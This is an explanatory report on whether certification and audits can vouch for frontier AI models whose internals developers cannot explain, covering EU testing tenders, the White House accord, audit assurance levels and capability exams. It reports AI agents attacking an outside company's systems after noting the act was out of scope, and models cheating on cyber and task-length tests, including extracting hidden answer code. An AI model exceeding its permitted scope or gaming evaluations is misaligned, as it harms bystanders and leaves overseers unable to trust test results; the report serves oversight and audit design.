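# Can a certification regime audit frontier AI when its developers say they do not understand its internal mechanisms?

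## What the question asks, and what developers say they do not understand

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these models. Governments have begun to pay outside contractors to test them, and pressure for independent checks has grown. On September 29, 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

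Certification would go further than that pledge, because an outsider would vouch that a system meets a standard, and people who will never examine the system would rely on the outsider's word. But developers say they cannot fully explain how their systems work. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked the US government to treat frontier models as it treats aircraft, with compulsory testing and auditing and the power to block a release. Whether the two positions are compatible depends a good deal on what "understand" means and what a certifier would be vouching for.

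### How developers train a model

An ordinary program behaves as it does because a programmer wrote the instructions. In Amodei's example, a delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed that feature. An auditor with questions about the feature can read the code.

To build a large language model, engineers first choose an architecture, usually a version of the Transformer, a neural network design. The architecture determines which numbers the computer multiplies and adds, and in what order, but it doesn't set the values of billions of those numbers, called weights, which start out random.

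Pre-training then sets the weights. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software compares this output with the token that really came next. In symbols, the aim is to find weights $\theta$ that make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

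Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives it. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The training software uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats the procedure on more text an enormous number of times. By the end, the model can continue a proof or a piece of code, but no engineer has decided how it does so. No term in the formula represents arithmetic, French, or honesty. Any mechanisms for these things in the weights presumably developed because they helped lower the loss.

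A model at this stage continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they repeat the procedure on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers to a task, and a scoring rule (often another model) gives each one a number called the reward. The software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use these examples and scores to convey the behaviour they want. They also write some instructions in plain words, such as in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's messages, but how closely the model follows them depends on the weights.

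People in the field therefore tend to talk about "growing" a model. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, used the word in an interview for *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) and said that developers are much less able to design specific behaviours than writers of traditional software are. Amodei compares the developer to a gardener who chooses the species, water, light and trellis but cannot say where each branch will go.

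### What they have admitted, and what they have not

Amodei's admission in April 2025 is still the fullest. He called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, its developers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level", why it chose certain words over others, or why it sometimes errs when it is usually accurate. The qualifier "at a specific or precise level" is important, but easy to omit when quoting him. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at a summit in Geneva in 2024, "We certainly have not solved interpretability." Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations.

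Developers' statements from 2026 are no more reassuring. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January, describes AI systems as "unpredictable and difficult to control" and training them to follow instructions as "more an art than a science". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote on September 1 that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", as VandeHei and Allen reported. Alignment auditing means checking whether a model sticks to the goals its developers intended, and Hubinger expects to need new techniques for it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of AI models in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching. NPR found the same worry among outside evaluators.

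Altman wrote on the same September 1 that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". He was talking about what very capable AI will do to the world, so the remark is not evidence either way about whether OpenAI can explain how its models work internally.

All of these speakers have interests. The April 2025 essay also recruits for Anthropic's interpretability team and argues for export controls on chips, and Amodei, who wants more spent on interpretability, has reason to stress how little anyone knows. But he also conceded that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical uses, which a vendor would be unlikely to invent. Better evidence, arguably, comes from people who were designing an audit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that staff at AI companies explain their own work to an independent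 auditor, without AI help, and that development of the work stops if they fail. Although the audit is meant to test comprehension, it does not require staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour or to exceed the understanding of deep learning "that prevails in the industry", evidently because its designers expect that nobody could pass if it did.

The developers do claim some knowledge of their models. They choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. They know that more computing power and more training tasks make models better, on a fairly smooth curve, at nearly every cognitive skill anyone measures. Amodei was among the first to document these "scaling laws". Researchers have also mapped parts of the internals. In his footnotes, Amodei compares models to economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain, all of which people understand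 in principle but not in detail. He said in 2025 that he would bet on there being a reliable way to diagnose problems inside even very advanced models within five to ten years.

Testing has also produced some evidence about how AI systems behave. Mallen told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current systems cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. He also said that it is very difficult for evaluators to learn much from test results about behavior outside the specific settings of a test. These views are compatible, and most of the dispute over certification is about how far test results apply beyond those settings.

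### Four things that go by the name of understanding

VandeHei and Allen write that the companies cannot fully control their AI because they do not fully understand it. That "because" joins things that can come apart. At least four kinds of knowledge or ability go by the name of understanding:

- Knowing how people built the system: the architecture, data, algorithm, rewards and instructions that went into it.
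- Predicting what the system will do, either in one situation or as a rate over many.
- Explaining why it did what it did. The answer may lie in its training history (which reward encouraged the habit) or in its internal computation (which operations on the weights produced this output).
- Controlling it, so that it behaves as its developer wants and goes on doing so.

A minor episode at OpenAI shows that a developer can build a model without being able to predict or explain its behaviour. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT after GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. OpenAI had the model's training records, but it had not predicted the habit and at first could not explain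 it.

The first clue was that "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT then offered, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. This was enough to predict where goblins would turn up, but not to explain why. Staff then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and found that the reward for a nerdy style had scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. OpenAI said it had "unknowingly" rewarded mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, probably because some of the model's own output containing goblins was used in later training.

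So OpenAI explained the goblins through the model's training history, without needing to identify which internal computations produce them. An auditor with the training records and permission to sample outputs could have checked the whole explanation without looking inside the model.

OpenAI had less success controlling the behaviour. It retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model also tended to mention goblins. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction not to mention them, and it published a command that lets users remove the instruction. Two testers could therefore examine the same weights, with and without the instruction, and correctly report different behaviour. A tester examines a deployment configuration, meaning a model together with its tools,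 permissions, safeguards and setting of use.

The case makes the method look better than it is, because mentions of goblins are easy to count. A tendency to cut corners when nobody is checking has no keyword to search for and may be rare, so the same investigation would be much harder to start.

Developers' hold on even the first item on the list, which they know best, may be weakening somewhat. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If that is typical, an auditor who asks how a company built its next model may find that staff know less about the process than their predecessors did. This gap would be separate from the opacity of the weights, since companies could close it by slowing down and reading the code, while nobody can yet read the weights that way.

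### Evaluation, audit, certificate, licence

People in the field use words like "auditor" and "evaluator" loosely. The two do different jobs, but the White House pledge groups them together in the phrase "auditor or evaluator".

An evaluation gives a model a set of tasks or scenarios and scores its responses. A regulator without the staff to run evaluations can issue a tender, a public call for bids, and hire contractors to build and run them. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. Auditors may use evaluations, but they may also read training records, interview staff and ask who can overrule the safety team. An evaluation of GPT-5.1 could have counted how often the model mentioned goblins, but finding the training reward behind those mentions would have taken something closer to an audit.

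A certificate is a formal statement by an authorised body that a named object meets a named standard. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, auditors for this standard check whether management processes exist. The certificates therefore cover how each company is run, and nobody can infer from them how a given model will behave.

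A licence is permission from an authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids, and the authority can refuse or revoke it. A company that lacks a required licence has to stop the activity, whereas a certificate may have no legal force. Amodei's June 2026 proposal would come close to licensing. A qualified third party would test models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

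Those four risks mix capability and propensity, which a tester has to keep apart. Capability is what a model can do at its best, and propensity is what it tends to do when it is free to do otherwise. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, while working on a benchmark. Investigators later read the reasoning text that one agent had produced before acting. According to VandeHei and Allen, the agent wrote "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then decided to carry on because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. A hacking exam might have shown beforehand that the agents had the skill, but no score on it would have settled whether they would use that skill on a bystander when they could not do their task, which is a matter of propensity.

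### The argument and the reply

The main argument against certifying frontier AI now is that a certifier would have to vouch for a system in situations nobody has tested. To do that, the certifier must know what kind of thing the system is and why good behaviour in tests should carry over, and developers say they cannot explain either at the level of mechanism. A regulator should therefore establish what the system is before commissioning tests, because otherwise it will certify only the answers the system gave in them.

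The main reply is that societies certify drugs, aircraft and people without fully understanding how they work. They rely on tests, records, monitoring after release and the power to withdraw approval. Companies are already releasing frontier models, so a regulator that waits for an explanation leaves the decision about release to them. On this view, a certificate can be useful before anyone understands the mechanism, as long as its issuer claims no more than the evidence supports.

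## What existing tenders, audits and certificates attest

A certificate's value depends on what the examiner looked at, how much access they had inside the company, and what they attested. The European Commission pays contractors to build tests for frontier AI but makes the judgements itself. Six American companies have promised to hire auditors. Lawmakers in California have proposed that the state register or license the people who do such work. Of these measures, only the California proposal for licensed certifiers would produce a certificate for a particular model.

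### What the EU bought for €9.08 million

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. In 2025 it issued a tender for outside help with testing them, worth €9,080,000 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The official notice, the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, splits the work into six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and what the Commission calls sociotechnical risks. The sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for testing models that act as agents.

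For each risk lot, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, an account of the steps by which an AI model could contribute to some harm. They turn it into concrete scenarios and set thresholds, meaning results that should prompt concern. In a made-up example, someone with basic laboratory training tries to grow a dangerous pathogen, and a test checks whether the model can find the mistake in a failed experiment. A regulator can make little use of the test score until someone has worked out how much that ability would help the person in the scenario, and how much help is too much. This work is arguably the most valuable part of the tender, and the contractors can do it without knowing how the model works inside.

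They also build new tests that stay private to the Commission. A developer can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, but they still pass through the developer's servers whenever a tester uses the developer's own interface. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions, and that auditors plant marked data in their tests to check later whether a model has trained on them.

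The contractors' other tasks are more routine. They fit existing public tests into the risk model, write a standard procedure and report template, and brief the AI Office on new models, incidents and testing techniques. On request, they also run larger studies, such as red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

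FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the group that won the CBRN lot, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, supply threat modelling, CBRN expertise and test engineering. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot. Its collaborators include the research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Few people do this work. Staff of GovAI and SaferAI, for example, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

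The Future of Life Institute reported that Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, has warned that EU member states lack money and technical experts, whom technology companies pay better. The Commission's budget isn't large either. FAR.AI's work runs for three years, and if the other contracts do too, the whole tender comes to about €3 million a year to cover six lots and every company the AI Office supervises.

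The tests matter because of the powers behind them. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a model's provider. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). It can appoint independent experts to do this, and can ask for access through an API, the interface by which outside software calls a model, or through further technical means, "including source code". Singling out source code is slightly odd, since the code that runs a model reveals its architecture but little about its behaviour. An auditor would want the weights more, and these would presumably also count as further technical means.

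Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The tender notice cites Article 89 on monitoring and Articles 92 and 93, but not Article 91. Even so, a good risk model should help the AI Office decide which documents to demand.

If a contractor finds that a model exceeds the threshold for cyber offence, the finding goes to the AI Office, which has to decide whether it amounts to a serious risk, probably after hearing from the provider. The Commission may then ask for changes. If the model stays below every threshold, the AI Office has no reason from those tests to act. The provider receives no certificate, and the contractor vouches only for its own results. The AI Act provides for certificates for some high-risk systems assessed by approved outside bodies, but not for general-purpose models.

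So the tender pays for evaluations but does not certify models or require them to pass a check before release. In the EU's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the Commission promised more capacity to evaluate frontier AI before release, including for cybersecurity. Earlier testing would give the AI Office more time to object, but it would not make developers wait for approval.

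### What the White House accord promises

The White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, calls for auditors but no particular tests. The six signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models during training and deployment for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and to ensure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems in them.

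The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text, which gives an outsider the job of assessing whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what each control is intended to do. If it designs a monitor to catch four out of five attempts by its agents to reach forbidden systems, and the monitor does, an auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended. The signatories have not agreed on how many attempts a control should catch.

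Still, an audit of controls suits opaque systems rather well, because it doesn't require an explanation of why a system might misbehave. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an auditor could have checked whether agents in their position could reach outside systems, and whether anyone at OpenAI would notice if they did.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. They committed to meeting regularly to work out standards and best practices. Until those standards exist, two companies could both report a favourable audit even if one auditor spent a year examining the model's weights and the other spent two weeks reviewing paperwork.

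The administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3, 2026, and set deadlines, according to a White House statement carried by Reuters in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. The auditor may therefore be hired up to a month before the standards are set. An early auditor could help expose gaps in the drafts, but one who helps write the standards will later be partly checking their own work.

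The December statement also described the auditor's job as to "monitor model safety", which is broader than the September wording. A company can satisfy the September text with an auditor who tests its alarms, but monitoring model safety seems to require testing the model too. Because the accord is voluntary, the companies will largely decide which of these jobs they hire auditors to do.

Alongside the accord, the federal government has a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, which President Trump ordered in June 2026. An official said that the administration had finished it by the August 1 deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that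 it was keeping the document private. There are decent reasons to hide individual test questions, but hiding the framework is harder to defend if outsiders are to rely on the results, because a customer who learns that a model did well in a federal review can't tell what it did well at.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing their models. It does not require them to use outside evaluators, but readers can see from the disclosures which developers did.

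### Four levels of assurance

Since "external auditor" covers such a range, Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state how much confidence it justifies, much as financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI. The costs below are their estimates, given "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
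|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off; its reasoning text; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Skills that take expert elicitation to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
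| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing power; safety documents; interviews across the company | The company's capability tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
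| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights and internals of all models; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | No training run above an agreed size went undisclosed | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

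The levels differ partly in how well they guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company's systems but draws the wrong conclusion about its overall risk. A company may submit its flagship product while staff use an internal model with wider permissions. It may change the configuration after the audit by relaxing a filter or adding a tool. The removable goblin instruction in OpenAI's Codex was a harmless example. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat does damage once other software strings many of its actions together. A company can also defend its public product well but guard its weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any of the audited safeguards.

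An auditor at AAL-1 can exclude few of these errors. They take the company's statements largely at face value, and their conclusion covers one system for a short time. In the table's example, the auditor therefore reports only that they found no evidence of an ability under stated conditions. How much can be concluded from such a result depends partly on statistics. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this kind of engagement an audit, but they argue that it still adds something to a company's self-assessment.

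At AAL-2 the auditor starts to gather their own evidence. They repeat some of the company's tests, look for signs that the model deliberately underperformed, and compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models to confirm that they are the same. They can also compare the written release procedure with what staff did. These checks catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. But confirming that a company followed its own release rule doesn't show that the rule was strict enough, and a reader could easily miss the difference.

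AAL-3 and AAL-4 add a great deal of access and surveillance, mostly to guard against the company lying. With tamper-proof logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections, auditors can show that a company trained only the models it declared. These measures don't explain why one of those models behaves as it does, which even an honest company may not know.

Brundage and colleagues partly allow for this. At AAL-3, their auditors do "comprehensive interpretability research", and they still list unknown weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques among the remaining uncertainties. At AAL-4, however, they say auditors have "a full understanding of the company's systems". The methods they list for that level would give auditors excellent knowledge of what the company built, ran and decided. If "full understanding" also means being able to explain the model's internal computations, surveillance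 cannot provide it. Most of the extra evidence at the top level is about the company's activities, so a reader who takes that level to mean that the model is very safe would be misreading it.

This is still somewhat theoretical. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. By their figures, auditing one company at AAL-3 could use up a year's worth of the EU tender's total funding.

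Developers have good reason to worry that an auditor with access to the weights might leak them or let someone steal them. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on locked-down devices, and there has been some progress on software that lets each side keep its secrets from the other. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, though only on small models that were not in production. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This rule is particularly important for opaque systems, because without it a company could benefit from an inconclusive finding that it had caused by refusing access.

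They also want audit findings to expire. A finding would name the model version, the safety settings and the route by which users reach the model, and it would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of these changed materially. Aviation and information security already have similar rules. But AI companies change their products much more often, and there is no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit. If the threshold is too low, a normal week of updates would invalidate any certificate, and if it is too high, certificates would remain valid after the systems they describe had changed substantially.

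An auditor also needs criteria to audit against, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists yet for frontier AI. Auditors can borrow criteria from the company's own safety policy, from laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and from the EU's code of practice. The company's policy is the easiest of these to check, but it is also the one the company can most easily make undemanding.

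### Who licenses, chooses and pays the examiner

Governments may struggle to hire enough qualified people to make audits routine. A state could instead license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations. The state decides what outcomes it wants and who may check for them. The licensed bodies work out the methods and examine the developers, and the state can withdraw the licence of any body that does the job badly.

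Private specialists are attractive because they can probably change their methods faster than a government department can. Brundage and colleagues, who favour private auditors under public oversight, add that an auditor with several clients can notice a weakness at one company that others share. Customers could rely on the same audit instead of each testing the model, and insurers would get some of the information they need to price the risk. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Because both are government bodies, their record is better evidence for outside testing in general than for private verifiers.

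California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, called for the state's attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models. A certificate would give the developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm that the model caused. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct.

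An auditor's enrolment under AB 1405 would mean that the state knows who the auditor is and that customers know where to send a complaint, whereas a certificate under the original SB 813 would affect whether an injured person could win in court. This legal defence gives developers a reason to seek certification that a voluntary scheme otherwise lacks. It also makes a lenient certifier very valuable to them, and leaves the injured person with part of the loss if the certifier was wrong.

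The main objection to private verifiers is that if developers choose and pay their examiners, the examiners have reason to please them. Making the fee independent of the result isn't enough, because an auditor may still fear that an unfavourable report will lose them the next contract or access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

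The small size of the market makes this worse. In other fields, auditors commonly treat a client as a possible threat to their independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An audit firm that worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord, and earned the same amount from each, would get nearly 17% of its income from every client, which exceeds both limits. It could take on other work to reduce those shares, but the firms that know most about frontier models are likely to be specialised.

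Many of the experts also hold shares in AI companies, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct stakes in a company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. They suggest that if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people who have recently left an AI company, those people might serve as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. These compromises are sensible in a small labour market, but a sceptical outsider will notice that they relax the requirement for independence.

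Current practice is looser than this. Developers and evaluators generally negotiate individual contracts under strict confidentiality, and the public sometimes does not learn who the evaluator was. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements with testers. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, calls for evaluators to disclose financial dependence and to be paid regardless of what they find.

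Defenders of private auditing reply that the usual alternative is for a company to assess itself, which is a worse conflict of interest. They can also point to financial auditing, where companies pay their auditors and investors still find the results useful. In the United States, though, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises those auditors. Congress created it after the scandals at Enron and other companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, able to inspect audits and revoke accreditation. They also want standard contracts, public registers of interests, and limits on selling consultancy to the companies an auditor examines. The financial precedent supports private auditing under a strong supervisor, but offers little support for introducing the auditors first and the supervisor later.

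The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which evaluate AI systems or certify products and could expect more work if audits became normal. (Being listed as a contributor does not imply agreement with every claim.) This potential conflict of interest is a reason to read the paper's cost estimates and timetables with some care. However, the paper argues against the payment arrangement that would be simplest for an auditor to sell. It calls for progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 it requires the money to come from somewhere other than the company under audit.

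They do not require this at AAL-1 or AAL-2, the levels they recommend for the near future and the only ones they thought feasible in 2026. So the audits that companies can buy now have the weakest protection against the buyer's influence. The shortage of auditors explains this weakness, but a regulator need not accept it. It could fund audits through a levy on developers and choose the auditor itself, even for a three-week test.

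Under the EU tender, the Commission picks the contractors and pays them from public money, so a developer that dislikes FAR.AI's findings cannot move the contract to another examiner. The developer might still be able to offer an examiner other work or withhold it, so disclosure and cooling-off periods are still needed.

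## What a capability exam can and cannot show

Even an examiner with no conflict of interest can report only what a model did in a test, and a regulator can learn more from a success than from a failure. A model that completes a task can do it, but a failure shows only that the model did not do the task with the prompts, tools and limits of that test. Someone with better tools or more money might get a different result. Using prompting, tools and training to bring out a model's full capability is called elicitation, and most disputes about low scores are about whether the elicitation was good enough.

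### What a success proves

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network named Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building it and, unlike in its earlier tests, had not planted a route in for the models to find. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

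A single success would have shown that the capability exists. Twelve out of twelve is also evidence of reliability, since a model that solved the test less than 78% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. AISI could establish all this without explaining how the weights produce the skill.

The test established less than the headlines suggested, though. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff watching it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also describes a fault in the simulated router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. So the models can take over a small, well-protected network that no staff are watching, once they have a foothold in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift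 in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the network's design, warned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

An examiner also has to check that a success is genuine. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found cheating in its cyber tests by all five models it examined, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models took shortcuts or did things that the rules prohibited. Scoring software that checks only the final answer can count such a run as a success, even though the model may not have used the skill the examiner meant to measure.

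### Why a failure proves less

GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed Zero Energy on every attempt. It may lack the skill, or it may have needed a bigger budget or different tools. But the two Astra models solved the test under AISI's conditions, so Sol's failure is more informative than a failure on a test that no model has passed.

Exam results depend heavily on the token budget. An agent works by producing tokens, which include its reasoning and commands, and examiners usually cap the number to keep costs down. AISI has noted that these caps made little difference until recently, because many models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. Now they can change the result. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish an earlier simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated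 the length of cyber task, in skilled human time, that the newest models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

A token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that most worry regulators. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a cap that barely affected older models' scores may greatly understate what newer models can do. AISI addresses this by plotting the score against the token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. On a health benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, so a failure there is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, although better tools or further training might still change the result.

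Models sometimes fail tests because they refuse the task or because the tools are faulty. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that AISI found both problems when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its tests. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer. Examiners therefore ask for versions with fewer restrictions. OpenAI gave the evaluation nonprofit METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR (2026).

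Good elicitation also takes time, which developers control. SecureBio, one of the contractors in the EU's CBRN consortium, publicly disclosed that it had four business days to test Astra's knowledge of biology before release. OpenAI had agreed to five, and the AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, NPR reported. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

Nearly every way of saving money on an exam (less time, smaller budgets, simpler tools) makes a model look less capable than it is. A company that wanted a low score could limit the examiners' access without interfering with the test itself.

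### Turning a score into a decision

The risk models in the EU tender are supposed to settle what score would matter for each kind of harm. Take a made-up rule under which a developer must add safeguards once its model can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The regulator might proceed as follows:

1. Measure the model with stated tools and budgets, and report a range instead of a single number.
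2. Take the top of the range, on the view that missing a real capability is worse than a false alarm.
3. Raise that figure by a margin, to allow for what the elicitation missed and for improvements before the next test.
4. Compare the result with 40 hours.

METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, suits a rule of this kind. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

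For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range is far below 40 hours, and METR judged the model to be a low-risk increment on its predecessors. But the result can still depend on how much margin the rule allows for better elicitation. If better elicitation multiplied the horizon by seven, as the bigger budget did in AISI's cyber tests, the top of the range would be about 41 hours. Seven is only an illustration, since METR uses different tasks and budgets, but a rule that doesn't state its margin lets whoever writes the report choose one.

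METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 went much less smoothly, because METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval | Under the made-up 40-hour rule |
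|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Top of the range at the limit |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Over the limit |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably | Over the limit |

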